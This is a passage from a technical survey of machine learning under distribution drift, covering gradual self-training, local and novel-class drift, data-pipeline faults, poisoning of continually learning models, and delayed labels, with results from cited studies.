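A limit on drift is also useful when there are no new labels. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, study a model that starts with labelled data and then receives a series of unlabelled batches. The current model predicts labels for each batch, and a new model trains on these pseudo-labels as if they were correct. The new model then labels the next batch.

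For example, suppose all negative items start at −1 on a line and all positive items at +1, with the model's boundary at 0. Both groups move 0.5 to the right per step. After one step they are at −0.5 and 1.5, so the old boundary still labels everything correctly. A new model trained on those pseudo-labels puts its boundary halfway between the groups, at 0.5, and the process repeats at each step. After four steps, the negatives are at +1, where the positives began. The correct label for +1 has changed from positive to negative, which is real drift, but retraining on pseudo-labels alone has kept the model accurate.

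Pseudo-labeling fails if it goes straight from the first batch to the last. The original boundary at 0 puts both groups on the positive side, so every pseudo-label is positive and the next model learns that mistake. The first and last batches alone also don't determine the correct labels, because the group at +1 could be the original positives or negatives that have moved there. The batches in between rule out one explanation, but only if the designer can assume that no item moves far in a single step. The vaccine in the screening example would violate this assumption, because it suddenly made some healthy people's blood tests look like those of infected people.

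Kumar and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits that rotate from upright to about 60 degrees and on the Yearbook portraits. The labelled portraits came from 1905 to 1935 and the test portraits from about 1969 to 1973.

| Method | Accuracy on rotated digits | Accuracy on later portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no updates | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the final batch only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
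| Self-training on all unlabelled images together | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The last two methods use the same unlabelled images, so the gain comes from using them in order. Regularisation, meaning training techniques that stop a network from fitting its examples too closely, was also essential. A model's predictions already match its own pseudo-labels, so training on them without regularisation changes the model little. In a separate comparison, turning regularisation off reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 45.8% on the digits and from 82.6% to 76.5% on the portraits.

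The inputs themselves have to change in small steps. In another test, Kumar and colleagues replaced 5% of the upright digits at each stage with digits already rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Total variation distance between stages was small, as the classical theory requires, but each replacement differed greatly from the image before it. Gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as using the final batch alone. Despite its name, the method therefore needs incremental drift, where items pass through intermediate stages, and fails on gradual drift, where new items replace a growing share of the old ones.

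Errors can also build up along the chain. Kumar and colleagues construct a worst case in which the loss can double every two steps, so a loss of 1% could reach 50% within 14 steps. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a milder bound under different assumptions. For T steps with n unlabelled items each, the final error is at most the initial error plus terms of order

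TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

where Δ is now the average distance between consecutive batches and TΔ is the length of the whole path. Too many steps add sampling error and too few make each jump large, so there is a best number in between. However, the paper's first lemma implies that a frozen model's error also grows by at most an amount of order TΔ. The bound therefore limits the harm that self-training can do, but the evidence that it beats leaving the model alone comes from experiments.

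*Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) proposes updating the model after each small batch of pseudo-labels, instead of labelling a whole stage with the old model, to slow the build-up of errors. This helps if the updates improve the model, but a bad update affects the next batch.

### Drift in one corner of the data

All these methods describe the size of drift with a single number, which can hide a severe change in a small part of the data. Suppose a classifier sorts items into ten equally common classes, with a 10% error rate in each. If 40% of the items in one class change so that the classifier gets them all wrong, its error rate for that class rises to 46%, but its overall error rate rises only to 13.6%.

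After a stable history of 1,000 items, the Drift Detection Method would take about 1,575 more items to raise an alarm. If each of the ten classes had its own detector, the one for the affected class would need only 19 items from that class, or about 190 from the whole stream, but ten detectors would produce more false alarms than one.

Aguiar and Cano (2024), in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, tested this effect on 2,760 artificial streams of 100,000 items. All but 24 streams contain one planted drift, which affects one class or several. The drift is either local (less than half of a class's distribution changes) or global (all of it changes). Each detector had 5,000 items to react. ADWIN detected 22.4% of local drifts in a single class, compared with 42.9% of global drifts in several classes. Over 90% of its alarms were false in both cases.

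Aguiar and Cano also compared two responses to ADWIN's alarms with a decision tree that kept learning but had no detector.

| Type of drift | No detector | Replace the affected branch | Replace the whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class, local | 66.9% | 70.7% | 50.1% |
| One class, global | 68.2% | 71.6% | 52.6% |
| Several classes, local | 60.8% | 65.2% | 44.9% |
| Several classes, global | 58.8% | 63.3% | 45.5% |

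Replacing the whole tree after a local drift in one class lowered the score by almost 17 points, because it discarded everything the tree had learned about the other classes. The many false alarms made this worse. Replacing only the affected branch raised the score by about four points on average.

Full replacement did better on eight real-world streams where several classes changed completely. It averaged 62.3%, against 59.5% without a detector and 63.6% with branch replacement. On one recurring stream it was the best of the three, at 68.0%, against 53.2% for the tree without a detector. So the right amount of retraining depends on how much of the data has changed, which an overall error rate doesn't measure.

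Models other than trees can also adapt locally. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the inputs into clusters of similar items, runs ADWIN separately in each, and retrains only where ADWIN raises an alarm. The method cut retraining effort by up to 75% with competitive accuracy, although constant retraining on a sliding window was often more accurate. The tests favoured the method somewhat, because the researchers created the shifts by altering clusters.

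### Classes that did not exist before

A novel class is a category that was absent from the training data. Suppose a system sorts disaster posts into landslides and floods, and then posts about wildfires start to arrive. If they make up 5% of the stream, the total variation distance may be only 0.05, but the system misclassifies every wildfire post. Retraining on pseudo-labels can't fix this, because "wildfire" isn't among the labels the system can assign. A designer also can't know in advance how many new classes will appear or what they will look like.

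Komorniczak (2026), in *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition*, describes a method called OWADD that looks for such classes without labels. It relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input and then tries to reconstruct it. The reconstruction is usually worse for unfamiliar kinds of input. OWADD works as follows:

1. It trains an autoencoder on the first batch of data and makes a copy.
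2. For each later batch, it measures the first autoencoder's reconstruction errors and compares random samples of them with earlier errors, using 15 t-tests. If more than 30% of the tests find a significant increase, it reports drift and retrains this autoencoder on the current batch.
3. It also measures the copy's reconstruction error for each item. If an error of that size was rare among the original classes, it marks the item as unknown.
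4. The copy stays unchanged until someone confirms that a new class has appeared.

Having two networks helps because a single autoencoder, if retrained after every alarm, would soon learn to reconstruct wildfire posts and stop marking them as unknown before anyone had labeled them.

Komorniczak tested OWADD on 1,950 artificial streams and measured how well it recognised new classes using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of known items accepted and the share of unknown items caught. Guessing scores 0.5. OWADD scored about 0.61 when the classes lay close together and up to 0.90 when they were far apart. It had the best average rank of the five methods, but its lead over ECSMiner, an older method, was not statistically significant.

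Even the best of these results would produce many false alarms if new classes were rare. With nine well-separated new classes, OWADD caught 95% of unknown items but marked 15% of known items as unknown. If 50 of every 1,000 items belonged to a new class, it would catch about 47 of them and wrongly mark about 141 known items, so three in four marked items would be false alarms.

The streams for this test also contained no drift in the known classes, so the test couldn't show whether OWADD can distinguish a new class from a known class that has drifted. It probably does this poorly, because the copy doesn't adapt to drift. The drift-detection test included both kinds of change, but Komorniczak counted the arrival of a new class as a drift, so a detector didn't have to tell them apart. Someone has to look at a few of the marked items to find out whether they are about wildfires or just describe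 floods in a new way.

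## What if the incoming data is noisy, broken or hostile?

A drift detector can show that the data or the error rate has changed, but not why. Random noise, faults in the data pipeline, irrelevant items and deliberate manipulation can all trigger an alarm. Each can change P(x,y) and so formally count as distribution shift, but retraining on the new data is often the wrong response. The table gives an invented example of each for the landslide filter.

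| Cause | Example | What a model learns if it trains on everything | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Labellers sometimes click the wrong button | Mostly the right pattern, but it needs more data | Collect more labels and keep the model |
| Pipeline fault | An update cuts every post off after 20 characters | A pattern that becomes wrong once someone fixes the fault | Fix the software |
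| Irrelevant items | Posts about the song "Landslide" multiply | Little that is false if the labels are correct, but pseudo-labels may teach it to accept the song | Label some of the new posts |
| Manipulation | Someone floods the stream with invented reports | Whatever the sender wants it to learn | Keep the posts out of training |

Random noise does the least lasting damage. Suppose 90% of posts with a certain phrase are relevant, and labellers flip a quarter of all labels at random. 70% of those posts now get the label "relevant". The majority label is still correct, but the split is closer to even, so a model needs several times as many posts to learn the pattern reliably, and a short window may not contain enough.

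### Faults in the data pipeline

If a weather service switches its data feed from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a reading of 30 means a freezing day instead of a hot one. The weather is the same, but P(y|x) has changed because x is the recorded number. This produces the same signal in a drift detector as real drift. A model retrained on the Fahrenheit readings works until someone switches the feed back to Celsius, which makes its predictions wrong again.

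*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz et al., 2023) gives a similar example from Meta. Suppose a new release of the Facebook app breaks the audio. The model that ranks people's news feeds gets worse because its audio features are wrong. The system then retrains the model on those features, so the model gets worse again when engineers repair the audio. Meta retrains its models every few hours or days, often before anyone can find and fix a bug. It tests each retrained model on recent data before using it, but the test data probably has the same fault, so a bad model can pass.

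The datasets behind Meta's models can have tens of thousands of features, and bugs almost always corrupt some of them. Many of these bugs do no harm, because a model can lose an unimportant feature without becoming less accurate. For most of the company's pipelines, serious failures affected no more than about one day in seven. An alarm can therefore come from a real data fault and still not be worth acting on. Engineers at Meta used to get an alert whenever the share of non-empty values in a feature fell by more than 30%, but they silenced it because it raised so many false alarms.

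Data validation means checking new data before a model trains on it. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that hundreds of product teams at Google used to check several petabytes of data a day. The simplest checks compare each row with a schema, a set of rules such as "age is a number and is never negative". A schema misses faults that produce plausible values, such as a temperature of 30 recorded in the wrong units. Comparing each feature's distribution with the previous day's catches more faults, but it also raises alarms on Black Friday and at weekends. With thousands of features to test, it raises some alarms by chance too.

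Shankar and colleagues developed a method called GATE to reduce false alarms. It summarises each day's data with statistics such as the mean and the share of missing values, and measures how far each is from its recent average. It then groups features that tend to change together, so that one audio bug doesn't set off hundreds of alarms. Finally, it compares the day with individual past days, so a Sunday can match earlier Sundays.

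The researchers tested GATE on two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month. At settings that caught 90% of failures, its precision was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. This result is based on few failures, only about five in one dataset under the strictest definition. The researchers also counted sharp falls in clicks as failures, though some may have reflected real changes in what users wanted. GATE also helped with diagnosis. In one case, after engineers had spent several days looking for the cause of a drop in performance, GATE showed that the most unusual group of features was mostly about audio.

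Checks on a retrained model can also be too strict, which leaves the old model in use as it goes stale, or too lax, which lets a broken model replace it.

### What real streams contain

*OEBench* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured missing values, outliers and drift in 55 real tabular data streams on subjects such as air quality, electricity and fraud. In 40% of the streams, more than 5% of items had missing values. In 90% of them, outlier detectors flagged more than 2% of items. In 80% of them, drift detectors found a change between neighbouring windows more than 10% of the time.

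The figures for outliers and drift are estimates, because nobody knows the true numbers. Diao and colleagues checked their estimates on artificial data. The outlier detectors were accurate, flagging 1.6% of items when 1.6% were outliers. The drift estimates look much too high, since the average drift score was 29% on a stream of 100 windows whose inputs changed only three times. A real stream could therefore pass the 10% mark with very little drift.

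More data did not reliably make models more accurate. In a test on air-quality data from the Tiantan district of Beijing, a decision tree trained on all 11 past windows had a loss of 0.347 on the next window, while one trained on only the latest five had a loss of 0.299. This is a single comparison, and the researchers chose the cut-off after finding drift near the seventh window, but the result fits the theory of window length. On another Beijing dataset, filling in three features that were often missing worked about as well as leaving them out. A sensor that often fails may also be unreliable when it does record a value.

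One bad value can ruin a model. A record in the second Beijing dataset gives the precipitation as 999,990, when the normal range is 0 to 100. After this record, a neural network's loss became enormous or infinite, while a decision tree's loss tripled but the tree kept working. A network multiplies each input by a weight, so an extreme input can produce an extreme update. A tree only checks whether the input is above a cut-off, so it treats 999,990 much like 101. A range check would have caught this error.

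None of the ten learning methods in the benchmark was best on every kind of stream. Adaptive Random Forest, which has a drift detector for each tree, took 30 to 1,000 times as long as other tree-based methods without a large gain in accuracy. On room occupancy data, its error rate was 25.0%, compared with 19.8% for a plain decision tree.

Later work suggests that missing data remains a problem. According to *TabFSBench* (2025), researchers still usually train and test models for tabular data with a fixed set of features. *Evaluating supervised concept drift detection for online imputation on wearable data streams* (Lima, Mota and colleagues, 2026) studied models that fill gaps in heart-rate data. When the reason for the gaps changed over time, models with drift detectors did worse than models that ignored drift, possibly because the detectors discarded models that were still useful.

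### When most items are irrelevant

About 6% of the posts in Suprem's landslide data were relevant. Suppose a filter catches 95% of relevant posts and wrongly accepts 5% of irrelevant ones. Out of 1,000 posts, it accepts 57 of the 60 relevant ones and 47 of the 940 irrelevant ones, so its precision is

57/(57 + 47) ≈ 55%

Nearly half of its positive pseudo-labels are wrong, although it labels 95% of all posts correctly.

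How much this harms a retrained model depends on which posts are mislabeled. Retraining would average out most random errors, because each mislabeled irrelevant post would have 19 similar, correctly labeled ones. But a filter's errors tend to cluster on posts that resemble real reports, such as posts about elections.

Suppose there are 94 election posts, and the filter accepts 47 of them and rejects the other 47. These are its only false positives. Relevant posts are rare, so the designer gives the two classes equal total weight in training, which is common practice. There are 104 positive pseudo-labels and 896 negative ones, so each negative one counts for 104/896 ≈ 0.116 of a positive one. If the new model can't tell one election post from another, it estimates the chance that an election post is relevant as

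47/(47 + 47 × 0.116) ≈ 90%

and accepts all 94. If it also accepts all 60 landslide posts, its recall rises to 100%, but its precision falls to 60/154, or 39%. In the next round, every election post has the pseudo-label "relevant", so further retraining can't correct the mistake.

Checking the accepted posts by hand would reveal the problem, but testing the new model against the pseudo-labels wouldn't, because its predictions match 95% of them. The hand check takes 104 labels instead of 1,000 and removes every false positive from the training data, though it doesn't find the three relevant posts that the filter missed.

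Irrelevant inputs also disrupt test-time adaptation. In *SoTTA*, Gong, Kim and colleagues (2023) took the severely corrupted photographs of CIFAR-10-C and mixed in images that belonged to none of the ten classes, such as handwritten digits and random noise. They measured accuracy only on the CIFAR-10-C photographs. Tent is a method that trains a network to be more confident. Its accuracy fell from 81.0% without the extra images to 52.1% with them, below the 57.7% the network scored with no adaptation.

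Their own method, SoTTA, adapts only to images that the network classifies with high confidence, and balances them across the predicted classes. It also favours parameter values at which small changes barely affect the entropy, so that a bad image that gets past the filter does less damage. SoTTA scored 80.0% with random-noise images in the stream. Without any irrelevant images it scored 82.2%, close to the best competing method's 82.4%, so the filter barely lowered the score on this benchmark. But the benchmark has no new kinds of relevant image, which the network might also classify with low confidence.

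### Hostile drift

Malware and intrusion data change partly because attackers change them deliberately. If security software detects a malicious program, its author has a reason to alter it. A model should adapt to this drift because the altered program is still malware, and the classifiers re-tested in *TESSERACT* had to deal with newer malware of this kind. Data poisoning is a different problem, in which someone supplies data to teach the model a wrong lesson. After deployment, it can affect only models that keep learning.

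Like Suprem, Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022) criticise drift research in *Learn to Adapt* for assuming clean data, known drift and immediate feedback. They also criticise it for paying little attention to attackers. Their example is an intrusion detector for industrial equipment that regularly retrains on new sensor readings. If manipulated readings look normal enough to avoid an alarm, they enter the training data as normal, and the model gradually learns to accept them. Gradual self-training has the same weakness. It works when the data moves in small steps and each group keeps its meaning, but an attacker has no reason to preserve that meaning.

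Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, tested five drift detectors, each paired with an adaptive decision tree, on 12 streams of one to ten million items each. In one experiment, they gave 5% to 25% of items a random wrong label. In another, they inserted 10 to 100 blocks of 250 artificial items, each block with a consistent false pattern. The table shows their scores for how well accuracy held up, averaged across the 12 streams. Higher scores mean less damage.

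| Detector | Random wrong labels | Consistent false patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the five existing detectors | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Korycki and Krawczyk's robust detector | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The false patterns did more damage than the random label errors, even though they affected far fewer items. A hundred blocks contain 25,000 items, about 2.5% of the shortest streams. Random errors partly cancel out, but a consistent pattern looks like a new concept, so the system adapts to it. With enough false patterns, the decision tree became less accurate than guessing when it used the existing detectors. Korycki and Krawczyk call both experiments poisoning, but the first tests ordinary label noise, since a capable attacker wouldn't choose labels at random.

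The robust detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the items in the stream, and it signals drift when the trend in its reconstruction error changes. It has two protections. One reduces the influence of items that differ greatly from the rest of their class, and the other switches off inputs that look corrupted. Without them, the network did only slightly better than existing detectors.

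Korycki and Krawczyk separate real drift from hostile drift by assuming that hostile items are a small part of the stream and often come in bursts, while a real new concept becomes more common over time. A patient attacker or a real concept that stays rare could violate this assumption.

Attackers can also interfere with test-time adaptation through batch normalisation. All the images in a batch share one mean and standard deviation, so one person's hostile image can change the prediction for someone else's. *MedBN* (2024) proposes using the median instead of the mean. If a feature is 1 for nine images and 101 for the tenth, the mean is 11 but the median is still 1. This works only while bad images make up less than half of the batch, so it doesn't help in a stream that is 94% irrelevant, where the median describes the irrelevant items.

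The danger depends on what the attacker can do. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023), poisoned inputs greatly reduced the performance of four adaptation methods, including Tent, though the models later recovered. Adversarial training, which adds hostile examples to the original training data, prevented the damage, but it took more effort and made the models perform worse in general.

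Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier studies exaggerated the risk by giving attackers unrealistic advantages. Some attackers could see the model's current parameters and other users' images, and others could send all their poisoned data before adaptation began. When Su and colleagues removed these advantages, adaptation methods proved more robust than earlier work suggested. But an attack designed for these stricter conditions did more harm than the earlier attacks.

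Su and colleagues found several promising defences, including ignoring low-confidence predictions, averaging a model's parameters over time, and restoring randomly chosen parameters to their original values. The last two also slow adaptation to real drift. For example, if each update moves a parameter 1% of the remaining distance to its new ideal value, it has covered only 63% of the original distance after 100 updates.

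### What a filter throws away

A filter that removes unusual items may also remove examples of a new concept that the model needs to learn. When Diao and colleagues ran outlier detectors on the Beijing weather and pollution data, the flagged items matched two real events, the flood of July 2012 and the extreme haze of the winter of 2014–15. A pollution model trained without those items would have few examples of the days when its predictions matter most. Removing outliers before training improved accuracy on one of two other datasets and didn't help on the other.

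Confidence filters have the same problem. Suppose 20 of the 60 relevant posts describe landslides in a new way and get scores of around 0.6. A system that trains only on posts scored above 0.9 or below 0.1 uses none of them. Its pseudo-labels may be almost perfect, but the relevant posts it trains on all use the old wording, so it never learns the new one. If everyone adopts the new wording, the system has no relevant posts left to train on.

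A safer approach is to set suspicious items aside without deleting them. The current model stays in use while a person labels a sample, and the system then trains on the items that prove genuine. But an attacker can exploit the need for labels. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that hostile items look like a new concept, so a system that requests labels for the most informative items will use part of its labelling budget on them. Even if the person recognises every hostile item, they have less time to label examples of real drift.

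## What if labels come late, in part or never?

A system that asks people to check doubtful items still has to wait for their answers. This wait, called verification latency or label delay, varies by task. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, note that a bank confirms card fraud weeks after the payment, when the dispute is over. A diagnosis has to wait for laboratory results, and a loan default comes months after the decision to lend. Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, give the example of surgical patients, whom doctors follow for several weeks before they can tell a normal recovery from a complication. Predicting whether a flight will be late is unusual because the wait for the label is roughly known in advance. The label arrives when the flight lands. In a US dataset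 that Prati and de Faria used, scheduled flights lasted 132 minutes on average and 655 at most.

Some labels never arrive. A team may have time to check only one post in a hundred, or may label one batch at the start and nothing afterwards. Prati and de Faria describe late and missing labels with a single rule. At time t, the label of item k is available if

k + L_k ≤ t and A_k = 1

where L_k is the delay, and A_k is 1 if anyone ever labels the item and 0 if nobody does. When people choose the items at random, the labels are few but representative. They are not representative when the model's own decisions determine which labels exist, as when a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

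### Late alarms

The Drift Detection Method raises an alarm when a model's error rate climbs well above its lowest level. In the earlier example, a filter's error rate jumped from 10% to 30%, and the alarm came after 104 posts. If every label arrives 1,000 posts late, the alarm comes 1,104 posts after the change. The filter makes 20 extra errors per 100 posts, so the delay adds about 200 errors.

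Partial labelling multiplies the waiting time, and delay adds to it. If the detector needs m labels, people label a share b of the posts, and each label takes L posts to arrive, then

posts until the alarm ≈ m/b + L

If one post in 100 is labelled and each label arrives 1,000 posts late, the alarm takes 104/0.01 + 1,000 = 11,400 posts, during which the filter makes about 2,280 extra errors. Hiring more labellers would shorten the 10,400-post part of the wait, but not a delay caused by a bank's dispute process.

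A late alarm can also be out of date. Suppose the election posts stop after 500 posts. Their first labels arrive another 500 posts later, and the alarm comes about 100 posts after that. By then the old model is accurate again, but the system discards it and trains a new one on 56 election posts.

Delay also weakens the theoretical guarantee for a sliding window. If the distribution moves by at most Δ per item, the oldest item in a window of n labelled items is now n + L steps old, and the bound becomes

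excess error ≤ √(d/n) + (n + L)Δ

The new term LΔ doesn't depend on n, so the best window length stays the same, and no choice of window reduces what the delay adds to the bound. In the earlier example, with d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, a delay of 1,000 items raises the bound from 0.19 to 0.29. With drift ten times as fast, the same delay raises it from 0.41 to 1.41, which is too high to guarantee anything.

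### Detectors with few or late labels

*Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* (Alencar, Cassales and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors, including variants, on seven artificial streams, each with 100,000 items and four planted drifts. In the hardest tests, either 99% of the labels were missing or every label arrived 10,000 items late. In one illustrative run, where a decision tree restarted at each ADWIN alarm, late labels lowered its accuracy from 81.1% to 66.3%.

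The clearest results come from MIXED, a stream with abrupt drift and late labels. ADWIN typically raised four alarms, one for each drift, an average of 10,032 items after the change. It needed only about 32 labels from the new distribution, but the first of them arrived 10,000 items after the change. The Drift Detection Method took 10,074 items.

STEPD, one of the two most consistent detectors in the 2026 benchmark, seemed much faster, scoring four detections out of four with an average delay of 153 items. But STEPD monitors errors, and no error from the new distribution could reach it for 10,000 items, so those alarms can't have been reactions to the drift. STEPD raised about 34 alarms per run, and some happened to follow a drift. A rank-sum test that raised about 2,450 alarms also scored four out of four, with an average delay close to zero. When labels are this late, a very short delay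 is evidence of false alarms.

The results for missing labels are harder to interpret. With about 1,000 labels in the whole stream, the rank-sum test raised about 2,490 alarms on MIXED. A detector that updates only when a label arrives can't raise more alarms than there are labels, so the count may include the same alarm many times.

Detectors that need no labels can still miss drift. STUDD trains a second model to imitate the main one and treats growing disagreement between them as drift. With late labels and abrupt drift, it typically found no drifts in five of the seven data streams. In four of those five, the artificially added drift changes the labelling rule but not the inputs, so no detector that uses only inputs and predictions could have found it.

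### What delay costs an image classifier

Botos and colleagues used about 25,000 hours of GPU time to measure how label delay affects a network that keeps learning. At each step, the network predicts labels for a batch of 64 or 128 new images. It then receives the correct labels for the batch from d steps earlier and trains on that batch and on older labelled images, within a fixed computing budget. In this plain training, the network learns nothing from an image until its label arrives.

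The experiments used four streams of images. CLOC contains 39 million photographs from 2007 to 2014, and the task is to identify which of 712 places each one shows. CGLM has 430,000 photographs of landmarks in 10,788 classes. The third stream has 14,696 satellite images of land use, and the fourth has 33,431 of the Yearbook portraits.

On CLOC, accuracy fell from 20.2% with immediate labels to 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps. About half of that drop already occurred at a delay of 10 steps.

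That is a large loss for a short delay. The longest delay, a hundred steps, covers 12,800 photographs, or about a day at the dataset's average of about 13,000 a day. The shortest was little more than two hours, in which places hardly change. Botos and colleagues attribute the loss to distribution shift, but they also cite evidence that images of the same category arrive in bursts. A network with immediate labels can therefore score well by repeating recent answers, and even a short delay removes this shortcut. Some of the measured loss probably comes from losing the shortcut rather than from drift in what places look like.

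The Yearbook delays were far longer, at about 3, 17 and 34 years, and reduced accuracy by 5, 20.5 and 34 percentage points. Part of the loss comes from the start of the stream, because a network without any labels performs at chance, and the longest delay lasts a third of the stream. The effect of delay during drift is clearer later in the stream, around 1970, when many male students grew their hair long. With immediate labels, accuracy dipped briefly and recovered. With delays of 3 and 17 years, it fell further and took longer to recover.

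More computation did not fully make up for late labels. On CLOC, with a delay of 100 steps, extra training at each step made almost no difference. It helped on the landmarks dataset, but a gap remained.

Botos and colleagues then tried to use the images still waiting for labels. Some methods trained on pseudo-labels. Others used self-supervised learning, which trains a network on tasks that need no labels, such as matching two altered copies of the same image. A third group, including Tent, used test-time adaptation. They report that none of the 12 methods beat plain training on late labels when given the same amount of computing, though their detailed results include small gains on the portraits, of up to 2.3 points. On CLOC, test-time adaptation made things worse, and at a delay of 10 steps it nearly doubled the loss that the delay had caused.

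Holding computing equal matters a great deal because pseudo-labelling and self-supervised learning take about twice as much computing per step, and plain training could use that extra computing on more labelled images. A hospital with idle processors and few labels doesn't face this trade-off.

### Choosing old examples that resemble new ones

The remedy that Botos and colleagues propose, importance-weighted memory sampling, uses new images only to decide which old ones to train on:

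1. A batch of unlabelled images arrives, and the network predicts a class for each.
2. For each new image, the method looks through a memory of past labelled images for those whose correct label matches the predicted class.
3. It measures how similar each of these is to the new image, using the cosine of the angle between their internal features.
4. It draws past images at random, favouring the most similar. One with a similarity of 0.9 is three times as likely to be drawn as one with 0.3.
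5. The network trains on the images drawn, with their correct labels, in place of the latest labelled batch.

A wrong prediction in step 1 can lead to a poor choice of examples, but unlike a wrong pseudo-label, it never puts a wrong label into the training data. The search takes very little computation because the network has already computed the features. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy the method recovered.

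| Stream | Loss at 10 steps | Recovered | Loss at 100 steps | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places (CLOC) | 4.5 points | 33% | 8.6 points | 16% |
| Landmarks (CGLM) | 7.8 points | 100% | 9.3 points | 87% |
| Satellite images | 2.5 points | 140% | 4.4 or 7.4 points | 45% |
| Portraits (Yearbook) | 5 points | 1% | 34 points | 0% |

Botos and colleagues give two different figures for the satellite images at 100 steps, so the last recovery rate there is uncertain.

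A recovery of 100% means that the new sampling method with delayed labels is as accurate as plain training with immediate labels. On the landmarks, replacing the latest labelled batch with random past images also raised accuracy considerably, so plain training was fitting its latest batch too closely. The new method might do even better with immediate labels, so the delay may still be reducing its accuracy.

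The method is a form of reweighting, so it relies on old labels still being right for similar new images. This can fail with the portraits if the network mistakes a long-haired boy for a girl, because step 2 then retrieves only girls, and training on them reinforces the mistake.

### Estimating accuracy during the wait

A team also needs to know how well its model is doing now, but its newest labels may be for predictions made weeks ago. Prati and de Faria estimate performance until the labels arrive. Suppose a fraud model has flagged ten payments whose labels are pending, and gives each a 70% probability of fraud. The method provisionally counts seven correct alarms and three false ones. When a payment's label arrives, the method replaces that payment's 0.7 correct and 0.3 false alarms with the real outcome.

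This works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the payments given a 70% probability of fraud turn out to be fraudulent. On the flight data, a decision tree's average confidence was 73%, but only 64% of its predictions were right. The accuracy estimate from its raw probabilities was 9 points higher than the estimate from labelled flights alone. Recalibrating the probabilities on the labels that had arrived reduced the difference to less than 2 points.

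Recalibration also has to wait for labels, so interim estimates can't reveal a real drift before the labels arrive. If the filter gives election posts the same scores in November as in July, its interim estimate of the error rate will still be 10% when the true rate is 30%.

In simulations where all labels arrived after about 25 items, correcting the measured recall with interim estimates made it less variable but no more accurate on average. When labels took about 60 items to arrive for positives and 5 for negatives, the correction made the measured recall less accurate. Recall measured on labelled items alone had an average error of −0.003, while the corrected figure was 0.055 too high because the calibration was based mostly on negatives, whose labels arrived first.

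The correction was also only partial on a stream of 284,807 card payments, where a simulated audit left most flagged payments unchecked and labels came late. Labelled payments alone understated recall by about 42 points, and interim estimates reduced the error to 14 points. But the interim estimates put the F1 score about two-thirds too low, while the labelled payments alone gave nearly the right figure.

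Rare classes lengthen the wait further. Recall is undefined until at least one relevant post in the window has its label. If a share p of posts are relevant, people label a random share b, and each label takes L posts, then the chance of having no such post is at most δ when the window is at least

L + ln(1/δ)/(−ln(1 − pb))

For the landslide filter, with p = 0.06, L = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, a window of 1,075 posts has a 99% chance of containing at least one labelled landslide report if people label every post. If they label one post in 100, the window needs about 8,700 posts. The formula also assumes that posts are independent, but reports of a disaster come in bursts. In one of Prati and de Faria's simulations, fewer than 1% of windows would have lacked a rare class if examples were independent, but 58% lacked one when examples came in bursts.

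### Alarms from label shift

Late labels make false alarms more harmful, because the replacement model has to learn from old data. Label shift can cause such alarms. For example, if half of all items are positive, a classifier with a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has an error rate of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 20%. If the positive share falls to 10%, the error rate rises to 28%, even though recall and specificity haven't changed.

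Prati and de Faria found that, for a classifier like this one, label shift could raise the Drift Detection Method's chance of an alarm by up to 70 percentage points. Their own detector keeps separate running averages for positive and negative items, so a change in the mix of classes doesn't change either average. Across 144 simulated settings, label shift barely changed its false alarm rate. It caught 86% of abrupt 20-point drops in specificity and 53% of equal drops in recall, which are harder to detect when positives are rare.

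Calling these alarms false is debatable, since the model's probabilities usually need correcting after label shift, even if the model doesn't need retraining. The detector also did much worse on real data in its original order. With thresholds set on shuffled data, it raised alarms in most runs on electricity prices and flights before Prati and de Faria had introduced any change. They could attribute only part of this to dependence between neighbouring items. The rest looks like real drift already in the data.

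### Second guesses and extra examples

While an item's label is delayed, the model keeps learning from other items, so it can predict that label again. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, compared this re-evaluation with oversampling, which trains a model on extra copies or synthetic examples of a rare class. They tested 15 classifiers on six artificial streams and six real ones, and scored them by G-mean, the square root of the product of the recalls for the two classes. A model that recognises 98% of common items and 50% of rare ones scores √(0.98 × 0.5) = 0.7.

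On the artificial streams, re-evaluation raised the scores of the oversampling methods by 0.10 to 0.14 at the longest delay. The revised scores hardly depended on the delay, because the last revised prediction came within 100 labels of the true label. Re-evaluation helps someone who can act on a revised prediction, such as an investigator with a list of open cases, but not a bank that had to approve a payment on the spot.

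The real streams varied much more. On forest-cover data, a delay of 1% of the stream lowered several methods' scores by more than half, and re-evaluation recovered up to 0.25. On insect data, delay made almost no difference, although ADWIN had detected 74 drifts there and only 45 in the forest data, so the number of detected drifts is a poor predictor of how much a delay will lower scores. On electricity data, scores dropped sharply at a delay of about a day and changed little after that. This resembles the CLOC result, since each electricity label depends strongly on the ones just before it.

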